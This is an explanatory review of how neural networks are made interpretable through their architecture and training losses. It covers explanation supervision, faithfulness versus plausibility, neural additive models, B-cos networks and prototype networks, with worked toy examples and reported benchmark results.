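# Making neural networks interpretable through their architecture and training loss, and the supervision this requires

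## Building interpretability into training, and the supervision it can use

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a collection of examples. The trained network often works well, but reading its weights does not explain why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability research tries to explain those answers in terms a person can follow. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) divides the field into passive and active methods. Passive methods try to explain a network that has already been trained. Active methods change the network's architecture (the arrangement of its parts) or its training process so that the trained network is easier to explain.

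Active methods often need more than ordinary training data. To reward a network for having the right reason, someone has to state that reason, and most datasets contain only answers. The information that training uses as its target is called supervision, and what a method can achieve depends heavily on which supervision is available.

### What ordinary training leaves open

Suppose the task is to sort photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. The training data are pairs (x, y), where x is a photograph and y is its label. The network f turns x into a prediction f(x), and a loss function L gives a number that grows as the prediction gets further from y. Training looks for weights that make the total small:

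minimise Σ L(f(x), y)

At each step, the algorithm calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

This formula uses only the network's output, so two networks with the same outputs have the same loss, however hard their internal computations are to follow. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) attribute the failures of after-the-fact explanation to this. The methods look for meaningful units inside the network, but nothing in training required the network to form them. Labels also carry no reasoning, as Tao and Shokri (2025) observe in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, so a network may learn any rule that fits them.

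For birds, one such rule is to classify by the background. Researchers built the Waterbirds dataset to study this by pasting birds from CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, onto scenes of land or water, as *AIM* (2025) describes. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A network that used only the background could therefore classify 95% of the training set correctly. The background is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the intended task.

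Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained a standard image network on these photographs and got 93.6% accuracy overall but 74.9% on the worst of the four groups. When they removed the 240 exceptions from the training set, accuracy fell to 68.4% overall and 33.4% on the worst group, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

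A toy version shows why. Let x₁ be +1 if the bird looks like a waterbird and −1 if it looks like a landbird, and let x₂ be +1 for water and −1 for land. The network computes a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and answers "waterbird" if s is positive. If bird and background match in every training photograph, then x₁ = x₂ and the score is just (w₁ + w₂)x₁. The loss depends only on the sum of the weights. A network with weights (1, 0) uses the bird, one with (0, 1) uses the background, one with (0.2, 0.8) uses mostly the background, and training has no grounds for preferring any of them. Show the last one a landbird on water and it computes −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, the wrong answer. The thesis *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) draws the practical lesson. When the data leave many accurate models open, an explanation reveals which one training happened to find, and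 a penalty on explanations can choose among them.

### Explaining afterwards or by design

A post-hoc explanation is one computed after training, by a method the model was not trained to support. Many are attributions, which score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the prediction. The simplest attribution is the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input value changes. In the toy network it is (w₁, w₂), which fully describes how the output depends on the inputs. For a photograph it is one number per pixel, usually drawn as a heat map.

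The input gradient can mislead because real networks are not linear. Madsen and colleagues point out that it measures the response to a tiny change, whereas a person generally wants to know what would happen if the lake in an image were gone. One could paint the lake grey, but a network that never saw grey patches in training may respond to them in ways that have little to do with lakes. Some explanation methods fail a simpler test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this test, from Adebayo and colleagues (2018), which replaces a network's weights with random ones. If a method's output stays the same, it explains nothing about the network.

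A model is interpretable by design if its own computation provides the explanation, without a separate tool. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that calling a model interpretable by design is a claim that needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, which weights parts of the input by relevance. Researchers treated these weights as built-in explanations until later experiments cast doubt on that use.

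### The two levers

The first way to intervene is through the architecture, by forcing the prediction through parts that a person can read. In general form, the network computes some readable quantities c from the input and then computes the answer from c:

x → c → y

If the network's last step is a sum, the score for an answer splits into one contribution from each readable part, plus a remainder from anything that bypasses those parts.

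A bird classifier of this kind might first score concepts, which are properties a person can name and recognise, such as "webbed feet" and "hooked beak". It then adds up the scores with fixed weights. A person can see which concepts led to "waterbird" and change a concept score by hand to see how the answer changes. But the architecture does not determine how the network arrives at each score, and it may infer webbed feet from the water in the image. Researchers call this leakage, because the score carries information that its name does not describe. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that, for attributions, a separate structure for each feature's contribution does not guarantee meaningful contributions.

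The other lever is the training loss. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, write it in a form that most later work shares:

total loss = task loss + λ × explanation loss

The task loss compares the network's answer with the label, and the explanation loss compares its explanation, usually an attribution, with a target. λ sets how much accuracy training can sacrifice for a better explanation, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. The explanation must be differentiable with respect to the weights, because each training step depends on how the explanation would change with them.

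In the toy network, we can use the input gradient as the explanation and penalise its background part, which makes the explanation loss w₂². Splits of the weights with the same sum still have the same task loss, but for any positive λ, the split that relies only on the bird (w₂ = 0) now has the lowest total loss. Here, the penalty doesn't reduce accuracy on the training set. Ross and colleagues introduced a penalty of this type in 2017. This kind of penalty doesn't change the architecture, so a network with millions of weights remains opaque, and finding the reasons for its outputs still requires a separate tool.

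Many systems use both the architecture and the training loss to make a network interpretable. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) describes models whose interpretability is "built-in architecturally and enforced through regularization" (extra penalty terms in the loss). Madsen and colleagues note that if an architecture has a remainder term and no loss keeps it small, the remainder can account for most of the prediction. The split into concepts is then exact but gives the reader almost no information.

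Ji and colleagues classify self-explaining architectures by the form of their explanations: attribution to input features, transparent mathematical functions, named concepts, comparison with prototypes (learned reference examples), and logical rules. Some networks combine several of these, for example by using logical rules defined over named concepts.

### Where the target comes from

An explanation loss needs a target, and a concept layer needs something to tie each unit to its name. Three kinds of extra supervision can provide these, and in a fourth case there is no extra supervision. For one photograph of a duck on a lake, the four cases might look like this.

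| Supervision | Example for the duck photograph |
|---|---|
| Ground-truth explanation: the correct reason for the answer | An outline around the duck, or the concept label "webbed feet: yes" |
| Annotation of an incorrect explanation: what the model should not rely on | A mark over the lake meaning "do not use this" |
| External knowledge: information from outside the training set | The rule "birds with webbed feet are waterbirds", or an outline drawn by another model |
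| Task label only | "Waterbird" |

Ground-truth explanations can be very specific. Tao and Shokri trained networks to tell Indigo Buntings from Blue Grosbeaks, two species that look identical except for beak size, and used a small square over the beak as the explanation. Whoever provides that explanation has to know that the beak distinguishes the species. Younesian et al. (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, call such labels costly and slow to collect for every training example because they require an expert.

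Marking what a network should ignore can take less expertise than marking what it should use. Rieger and colleagues used photographs of skin lesions in which a coloured patch appeared in about half of the harmless cases and none of the cancers. Someone without medical training can see that the patch is irrelevant. Rieger and colleagues set its target importance to zero, and found the patches with a program that looked for regions unlike skin in colour, so nobody had to mark them by hand.

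Tao and Shokri object that penalising a wrong reason does not lead a network to the right one. The toy network illustrates this if we add a third feature that also matches the labels, such as the photograph's tint. Penalising use of the background does not prevent the network from relying on the tint. They also argue that anyone who already knows of a shortcut would do better to delete it from the data. Their first objection is weaker when an image splits cleanly into bird and background and the annotator marks all of the background, because the mark then gives the same information as an outline of the bird. It is strongest when the annotator has noticed only one of several shortcuts.

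External knowledge replaces some of the human labour. Roder and Schweighofer labelled the bird's position in 287 photographs, trained a small network on those labels, and used it to outline the birds in the rest. They mention SAM 3, a general-purpose model that outlines objects, as an alternative that needs no new labels. However, it may do poorly on industrial or scientific images unlike those it was trained on. They then used the outlines to paste birds onto other backgrounds, changing the data but not the loss or architecture. Even without the 240 exceptions, accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.4% to about 92%. For text, Madsen and colleagues built a system that labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with concepts from a library of more than 33,000, far more than human annotators could cover.

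A method trained with only task labels can still constrain the form of an explanation, for instance by requiring it to use few features, but it cannot specify which features. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) warns that annotation-free methods may settle on meaningless image regions. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a similar tradeoff for concepts, where learning them without labels is more efficient but less trusted.

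Supervision can be wrong as well as missing. If the annotator marks the duck by mistake, the loss penalises w₁ and training pushes the model to rely more on the background. Rieger and colleagues caution that wrong explanations produce a wrong model, just as wrong class labels do.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two properties of explanations that people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which in practice means how well it agrees with what they consider the right reason. Faithfulness, which some papers call "fidelity", is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes.

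In the toy network with weights (0.2, 0.8), a waterbird on water gets a score of 1. An explanation that attributes the whole score to the bird is plausible, but it implies that removing the background (setting x₂ to 0) would leave the score at 1, when the score actually drops to 0.2. Madsen and colleagues use this comparison to define faithfulness. An attribution is faithful if it predicts the effect of such interventions to within a stated tolerance, and if training prepared the network for the altered inputs. The definition needs a tolerance because an explanation simplifies and so will nearly always be somewhat off. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree for the same reason.

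Plausible but unfaithful explanations are easy to produce. A text generator attached to a classifier and trained on human-written reasons will produce similar reasons regardless of how the classifier made its decision. Human labels cannot test faithfulness, because they contain no information about what the network used. An annotator's outline of a bird, for example, records only where the bird is in the image.

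An explanation loss that rewards agreement with human labels may therefore improve a model's explanations without making it rely much less on shortcuts. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) measured this risk by pasting pictures of clothing onto photographs and planting shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the class, or a colour cast over the whole image. Losses that used outlines of the clothing to guide the attributions moved them onto the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer worked by at most 1.6 points on average. Using the same outlines to mask out everything but the clothing in extra training images raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

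In one setting, where a coloured square correlated strongly with the class, combining these objectives improved accuracy and made the explanations look much better, but the explanations scored lower on faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues think the explanations shifted towards the clothing more than the model did. A network trained without these objectives could have highly faithful explanations that highlighted the square.

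Hiding part of an image can show what a classifier relies on without any attribution. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports this test on a Waterbirds classifier, using 1,000 test images. With only the foreground visible, average accuracy barely changed, from 84.7% to 84.1%, and worst-group accuracy rose from 70.5% to 78.1%. With only the background visible, average accuracy fell to 61.3% and worst-group accuracy to 30.3%. The classifier therefore relies mostly on the bird, and the background lowers its worst-group accuracy. The foreground regions came from the model's own segmentation, so the test is less independent than one with human outlines.

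### Quality and content

Improving an explanation can mean two things, and only one of them requires somebody to know the right answer. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation's quality from its content. Quality covers accuracy and stability. For accuracy they take a simple function g that serves as the explanation near an input x, and average its squared error against the network f over nearby inputs x′:

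average of (g(x′) − f(x′))²

For stability, they average the squared difference between the explanation at x and the explanation at x′. Both numbers can be computed from the network alone, so a training penalty can lower them without any knowledge of birds. Their own method, ExpO, works this way. The penalty of Ross and colleagues acts on content, meaning which features the network uses, and it needs a person to specify which features are good or bad.

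The toy network shows how different these are. Its score is linear, so the input gradient describes it exactly and is the same for every photograph. Both errors above are zero for the weights (1, 0) and for (0, 1), so a penalty on quality cannot favor the network that uses the bird.

*A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) writes the two aims as separate terms of one loss:

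task loss + α × explanation supervision + β × explanation regularisation

The α term compares the explanation with a correct one from a human annotator, so it applies only to examples with an annotated explanation. The β term depends only on the explanation itself, so it can apply to every example in the dataset.

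## Networks whose prediction is a sum of readable contributions

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results:

f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ + θ₀

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* gives three reasons why people can follow such a model. Each input is something observed, such as a patient's age. Each coefficient shows how strongly its input raises or lowers the prediction. And because the model only adds the terms, a reader can consider each one separately. But a fixed coefficient can describe only a straight line. A patient's risk of dying may be lowest at a normal heart rate and higher on either side, which no single coefficient can represent.

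Several neural networks keep the sum but make its terms more flexible. They train on ordinary task labels, so nobody has to supply explanations. The design and the data determine how much accuracy they lose and how readable the sum is.

### Coefficients that change with the input

David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola, who wrote the 2018 paper above, let a neural network compute new coefficients for every input:

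f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x) hᵢ(x)

The values hᵢ(x) are the units of the explanation. For tabular data they can be the columns, and for images the network learns them. The contribution of unit i is its value multiplied by its coefficient θᵢ(x).

This form alone guarantees very little interpretability, because a network whose coefficients can depend on the input in any way is about as hard to understand as any other deep network. For example, with a single input, h(x) = x and θ(x) = x give f(x) = x². At x = 3, the coefficient is 3 and the contribution is 9, which equals the output. But a reader who treats 3 as a fixed coefficient will expect the output to rise by 0.3 when x rises by 0.1. It rises by 0.61, because the coefficient grows too.

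The stability penalty measures this gap. By the product rule, the gradient of f has two parts:

∇f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x) ∇hᵢ(x) + Σ hᵢ(x) ∇θᵢ(x)

The first sum is what the gradient would be if the coefficients were constant, and the second comes from changes in the coefficients. The penalty is the distance between the true gradient and the first sum:

‖∇f(x) − Σ θᵢ(x) ∇hᵢ(x)‖

In the example this is |6 − 3| = 3. Used as an explanation loss, the penalty pushes the network to behave like a linear model around each input, but allows the coefficients to differ greatly between distant inputs. Like the ExpO penalty, it improves an explanation's quality without specifying its content.

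Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tried this on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with scores for their risk of reoffending. The penalty made the explanations for two defendants who differed only in the race variable more consistent with each other. The network was 82.02% accurate, against 78.54% for logistic regression, the standard linear classifier. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% at its strongest setting, which is a small loss, but both tasks are easy.

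Single pixels make poor units for an explanation, so for images the network learns its own units. One part compresses the image into a few numbers, the hᵢ(x), and another part rebuilds the image from them. The loss penalises rebuilding errors and also encourages the network to use few units for each image. Nobody labels the units, so a person works out what each one represents by looking at the training images that activate it most.

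On the digits, one unit seemed to respond to diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the units mostly responded to dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. The network mistook one deer for a ship, and its explanation suggested that a blue background had counted against "deer". Such an explanation helps to find the error only if somebody guesses correctly what the unit represents. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola judged readability by inspecting examples like these.

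### One curve for each input

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, replaced each straight line of the linear model with a curve:

score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each fₖ is a small neural network that receives only input k. Plotting fₖ against xₖ shows everything the model does with that input, since no other input can affect the curve. The plots therefore describe the model exactly, and a lookup table read off each curve could replace the small network that produced it. After training, each curve is shifted to average zero over the training data, so that a contribution shows how far an input moves the score from its baseline.

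Ordinary networks tend to learn smooth curves, but real data contain jumps. So Agarwal and colleagues built a hidden unit that multiplies its input by e^w instead of the weight w, so a small change in w can produce a very steep slope. They also trained many copies of the model and drew their curves on the same plot, which shows where the curves differ.

One of their models predicted deaths in intensive care. Its curve for a measure of how well oxygen passes into the blood had a sudden drop in risk at 332. Most patients had never had the measurement, usually because doctors saw no need, and the dataset gave them the average value, 332, which caused the drop. Another curve showed a lower risk of death for patients with AIDS. Doctors thought this was probably right, because AIDS is more treatable than many other conditions that put people in intensive care. These conversations with doctors were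 a check on the curves, but the paper has no controlled study of whether people use the curves well.

The table compares the accuracy of neural additive models with a linear model and an unrestricted neural network. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Task | Linear model | Neural additive model | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in intensive care (AUC, higher is better) | 0.791 | 0.830 | 0.832 |
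| Card fraud (AUC, higher is better) | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.978 |
| California house prices (error, lower is better) | 0.728 | 0.562 | 0.492 |
| Credit scores (error, lower is better) | 4.344 | 3.490 | 3.324 |

The additive model is almost as accurate as the unrestricted network on the first two tasks. On house prices, its error is 14% higher than the unrestricted network's, though still far below the linear model's. This may be partly because the effect of location depends on longitude and latitude together. The longitude curve jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles, but the model has to add the same amount for every district at a given longitude, however far north or south of these cities it is.

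The bird and background inputs x₁ and x₂ from the earlier toy network, each +1 or −1, show why no choice of curves can solve this. Suppose the task is now to say whether the two match. The score must be positive for the two matching cases and negative for the other two:

f₁(1) + f₂(1) > 0 and f₁(−1) + f₂(−1) > 0

f₁(1) + f₂(−1) < 0 and f₁(−1) + f₂(1) < 0

Adding the inequalities in each line shows that the same four terms would need a positive sum in the first line and a negative sum in the second, which is impossible. Adding a function f₁₂(x₁, x₂) for the pair solves this, and a reader can still view that function as a heat map. Older additive models built from decision trees include up to ten such pairs. Agarwal and colleagues left pairs out, and warn that adding them may make the model harder to read.

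Exact curves also do not determine which of two correlated inputs a model should use, and neither did the labels in the earlier linear example. Agarwal and colleagues randomly switch off whole feature networks during training, which spreads the contribution over the correlated inputs. In the bird example, this would assign part of the contribution to the background.

Spreading contributions during training works against a repair that they propose. Their model of reoffending predicted higher risk for Black defendants, and they suggest keeping race in the model during training and then setting its curve to zero. If they removed race before training, correlated inputs could absorb its effect. But when training spreads contributions, some of that effect may already be in the other curves.

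### Deep networks that reduce to a linear map

Additive models handle inputs separately, so they are poorly suited to photographs, where a single pixel means little without its neighbours. *B-cos Networks* (2022) introduced networks that let inputs interact through many layers and still produce a prediction that is a sum of contributions. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended them to most standard image architectures.

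An ordinary unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results, which gives wᵀx. A B-cos unit first rescales its weights to length 1, written ŵ, and then multiplies by a power of the cosine of the angle between weights and input:

B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

With B = 1 this is a plain linear unit. With B = 2, an angle of 60 degrees, whose cosine is 0.5, gives half the linear unit's output. The output cannot exceed the length of x, and reaches it only when the weights point in the same direction as the input. Training rewards a high score for the correct class, so it pushes the weights to line up with the patterns that identify the class.

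The reduction to a linear map comes from treating the cosine factor as part of the weights. For any particular input the factor is just a number, so the unit is linear with weights ŵ multiplied by that number. A whole layer is then a matrix W̃ that depends on the layer's input a, and a stack of layers is a product of matrices:

f(x) = W̃_L(a_L) … W̃₂(a₂) W̃₁(x) x = W(x) x

The contribution of input j to a class's output is its value xⱼ times its entry in that class's row of W(x), and these contributions sum exactly to the output. The network can't have bias terms, which are constants added inside a layer, because a constant wouldn't belong to any input. Ordinary image networks also reduce to a linear map for each input, but with an added constant. In some of the small networks that Böhle and colleagues tested with bias terms, this constant made up most of the difference between the two highest-scoring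 classes.

Here is a tiny B-cos network with B = 2. Its input has two numbers, 4 for the bird and 3 for the background, so the input vector has length 5.

| Unit | Weights | ŵᵀx | Cosine | Output | Effective weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | (0.8, 0.6) | 5 | 1 | 5 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Second hidden unit | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Output unit, applied to (5, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | (0.36, 0.48) |

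Combining the layers gives one weight for each input:

0.36 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.48 × (0, 0) = (0.288, 0.216)

The bird contributes 0.288 × 4 = 1.152 and the background contributes 0.216 × 3 = 0.648. Together they make 1.8, the network's output.

Removing the background by changing the input to (4, 0) and running the network again gives an output of about 0.05, not the 1.152 left by subtracting the background's contribution. The effective weights depend on the whole input, so removing the background also changes the weight on the bird. The second hidden unit, which previously output 0, now outputs −1.44 and cancels most of the first unit's output.

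*B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) describes the faithfulness of B-cos explanations as "established by construction". This is true in that the contributions account for the whole output. Madsen and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires an explanation to predict what happens when the input changes. The construction does not guarantee this, so it has to be tested by experiment for B-cos networks. A neural additive model meets the stricter definition for its own inputs, because setting a curve to zero changes the score by exactly that curve's contribution. The stability penalty of self-explaining networks encourages a similar property, but only for small changes to the input.

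### B-cos networks on images, text and molecules

Böhle and colleagues measured how much accuracy this approach loses on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, and found that the drop varied a lot with the architecture. A standard ResNet-50 lost 0.2 percentage points under the usual training procedure and 1.4 under a longer one. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer design whose training procedure had been tuned closely to the original network, lost 5.0 points. Among plain vision transformers, the smallest lost 10.3 points and the largest 0.7. Much of the gap for the older networks seems to come from removing bias terms, because it mostly disappeared when the ordinary networks were also trained without them.

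One test of the explanations puts nine images of different classes in a grid and measures how much of the positive contribution to each class falls on the image of that class. Spreading the contribution evenly over the grid would score 11%. The B-cos ResNet-50's own explanations scored 90.2%. Integrated Gradients, a common post-hoc attribution method, scored 32.7 points lower on the same network.

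Some of Böhle and colleagues' networks learned to use the edges of the image to raise the score of every class, then use the object to lower the scores of the wrong ones. The contributions still added up exactly, but the heat maps highlighted the border of the photograph. Böhle and colleagues fixed this by changing the training targets so that the ideal score for a wrong class was zero instead of a large negative number.

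*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) applied the design to language models. The researchers took BERT, an older model widely used for classifying text, removed its bias terms, replaced its linear layers with B-cos layers and fine-tuned it on each task. Starting from BERT avoided training a new model from scratch. Accuracy fell by about 1% on news topics and hate speech, and from 94.06% to 89.85% on film reviews. Adding 20 rounds of training on unlabelled text before fine-tuning raised accuracy on film reviews to 91.75%.

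Wang and colleagues also tested the explanations by hiding the words with the largest contributions and measuring how far the model's confidence fell. The drop was on average 14.63 points larger than with the best post-hoc methods on ordinary BERT. Post-hoc methods applied to the same B-cos model also did worse. This is evidence that the contributions identify words whose removal matters, despite the problem in the toy example. Five annotators also rated explanations for 50 examples on a scale of 1 to 5. They found the B-cos explanations easier to understand and agreed with them more. All five were students of computer science or computational linguistics, and the ratings do not measure whether the explanations helped anyone spot a mistake.

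A model with readable contributions can still learn biased associations. Among hate-speech test examples containing the word "black", 49.02% had a positive label. Ordinary BERT gave a positive label to 52.94% of them, the B-cos model with B = 1.5 to 56.86%, and one with B = 2.5 to 73.53%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a high B makes the model rely on fewer words, which can amplify biases in the data. The explanations may make these biases easier to find, but removing them requires a further intervention. The experiments cover only text classification and don't show how well the approach works for models that generate text.

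Performance drops more in the graph networks of Groß and colleagues, which classify molecules by treating atoms as connected points. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.80 to 0.72 on a cancer-screening dataset and from 0.79 to 0.73 on a dataset of compounds tested against HIV. The explanations did well on tasks where the right answer was known. In one artificial chemistry task, the label depended on eight particular atoms, and the overlap between those atoms and the eight with the largest contributions was 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients on an ordinary network scored 0.83. Groß and colleagues point out that this overlap measures plausibility, not faithfulness. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) extends the method to image generators.

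### When the terms have no names

Ji and colleagues express self-explaining networks and B-cos networks as the same weighted sum with different constraints on the coefficients. None of these constraints makes the quantities being summed meaningful. Agarwal and colleagues note in a footnote that additive models are interpretable only if their features are.

An additive model's curves are useful only if people know what its inputs mean. To protect customers, the publishers of the card-fraud dataset had replaced every input except a transaction's time and amount with mathematical mixtures of the original variables. The additive model was as accurate as an unrestricted network, and each curve showed exactly how an input contributed to the prediction. But a fraud investigator can learn almost nothing from a curve showing that risk rises with an unnamed mixture. The designers of the intensive-care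 table had already given its columns names such as age and heart rate, so the model needed no additional supervision there.

Photographs have no such columns. A B-cos heat map can show that the pixels around a bird's feet raised the score for "waterbird", but not whether the network responded to webbing, colour or the water between the toes. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining B-cos layers with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite another network's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. The rest of the network receives only the rewritten version, so the class score is a sum of contributions from these features. Each feature's activity is in turn a sum of contributions from pixels. For one photograph of a school bus, a feature that responds to yellow supplied 4.3% of the "school bus" score.

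Training does not name these features. Other researchers have checked learned features against labels for parts of objects, but these labels often did not fit. For example, one feature followed ships' masts, which had no label, and another followed the white stripe on a dog's face, a finer detail than the labels recorded. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore measured a feature's consistency by checking whether the regions that activate it have similar representations in a separate vision model. In their user study, people found the features easier to interpret than those from earlier methods. A person still has to look at the examples and decide what each feature means, unless the network learns from concept labels.

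## Networks that compare inputs with learned examples

Prototype networks build example images, or parts of them, into the model and compare new inputs with these prototypes, whereas the images that help a person interpret FaCT's features are not part of the network. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design, the prototypical part network (ProtoPNet). In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, ProtoPNet matched the head and wing to a head and a wing from training photographs, with similarity scores of 6.499 and 4.392. The score for each species is a weighted sum of such similarities.

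### From photograph to class score

ProtoPNet begins with a standard image network, which turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches. Each patch z is a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers describing one region of the photograph. A prototype p is a list of the same length. The network computes the squared distance between the prototype and every patch, then converts it into a similarity:

d² = ‖z − p‖²

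similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The constant ε keeps the similarity finite when the patch and prototype are identical. With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 0 gives a similarity of 9.2, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities as a measure of how strongly the part appears anywhere in the image.

Here is a toy version with two classes and two prototypes for each, applied to a photograph of a duck.

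| Prototype | Class | Squared distance to closest patch | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck's foot | Waterbird | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Duck's bill | Waterbird | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Finch's beak | Landbird | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Finch's claw | Landbird | 1 | 0.7 |

The last layer is linear and has no constant term. At first, its weights are 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others:

waterbird: 4.6 + 2.4 − 0.5 × (1.1 + 0.7) = 6.1

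landbird: 1.1 + 0.7 − 0.5 × (4.6 + 2.4) = −1.7

Chen and colleagues' bird network works the same way with ten prototypes for each of the 200 species in CUB, or 2,000 in total.

### How the network learns its prototypes

Training has three stages. The first keeps the last layer fixed and adjusts the image network and the prototypes together to minimise

classification loss + λ₁ × cluster loss + λ₂ × separation loss

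The cluster loss is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training image and any prototype of the correct class, averaged over the training set. The separation loss is the same average for prototypes of other classes, with a minus sign. The duck above contributes 0.01 to the cluster loss and −0.5 to the separation loss, so training lowers the total by moving the duck's patches closer to waterbird prototypes and further from landbird ones. Neither loss depends on whether a patch shows a bird, so a patch of lake that appears behind every duck and no finch would also make both losses low.

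At this point a prototype is a list of numbers that doesn't yet correspond to a patch of any image. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the closest patch from any training image of its class. Chen and colleagues prove that if projection moves the prototypes only slightly, images that the network classified correctly by a wide enough margin are still classified correctly.

The third stage adjusts only the last layer, with a penalty that pushes the negative weights towards zero. If they reach zero, the toy scores become 7.0 and 1.8, and the explanation no longer includes reasons such as "it does not look like a finch".

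ProtoPNet's effect on accuracy on CUB depended on the underlying image network. It was 1.5 points more accurate than the ordinary version of one network (76.1% against 74.6%) and 3.5 points less accurate than the ordinary version of another (78.0% against 81.5%). Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets gave an accuracy of 84.8%.

The loss uses only class labels, so nobody has to mark feet or beaks. However, Chen and colleagues got these results on photographs they had cropped using the rectangles that CUB supplies around each bird. On full photographs, the three single networks for which they report results were 4 to 6 percentage points less accurate.

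A person must also judge what the matched patches have in common. The names in the toy table are only there to help the reader; a real ProtoPNet shows just two patches and a number. As with a B-cos heat map, a match between two webbed feet does not show which property of the patches mattered. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore adds an explanation to each prototype.

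### Closeness in the network and likeness to the eye

A match is informative only if patches that are close in the network's representation also look alike to people, and for the same reason. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that patches can be close in the representation but look different to people, or look alike to people but be far apart in the representation.

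In one experiment, researchers changed the pixels of bird photographs by at most 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice. They chose the changes so that, for example, a prototype of a bird's head would match the stomach better than the head. Across 200 correctly classified photographs, the changes moved at least one of the five strongest matches to a different place in 99.5% of cases for one network and 93.0% for another. Training on deliberately altered images reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on normal photographs by about 20 percentage points.

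In their other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues applied heavy JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, leaving traces that people barely see. This might happen by accident, without an attacker, if the photographs came from different sources. Three ProtoPNets scored between 80% and 82% when the test photographs had the same pattern of compression, but only 45% to 50% when none were compressed. The networks had learned to use compression as a shortcut. Their explanations didn't reveal this, because the matched patches still looked alike to a person. Compressing training images at random, regardless of species, removed most of the gap.

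In a more recent experiment, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, trained ProtoViT, a descendant of ProtoPNet, to recognise the species in CUB. They then replaced each bird prototype with the closest patch from a set of car photographs and fine-tuned the network. The best version's accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 85.7%, though the smallest version's fell from 84.5% to 77.8%. In one explanation, the strongest reason for "Least Auklet" was the similarity between the bird's eye and a car headlight, scored at 3.23 out of 4. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the prototypes are meaningful. Baniecki and Biecek add that pictures of real birds can also mislead, because a person who sees two similar wings tends to assume that the network matched them as wings.

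### What people can do with the explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four explanation methods in 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited online. For ProtoPNet, the researchers used bird photographs and hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the matched patches.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 73.2% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions, but also 53.6% of its wrong ones. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to choose the right one. They succeeded 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants who saw heat maps from Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method, on an ordinary network scored 71.2%. The comparison is rough because the displays differed, but building the explanation into the network gave people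 no visible advantage here.

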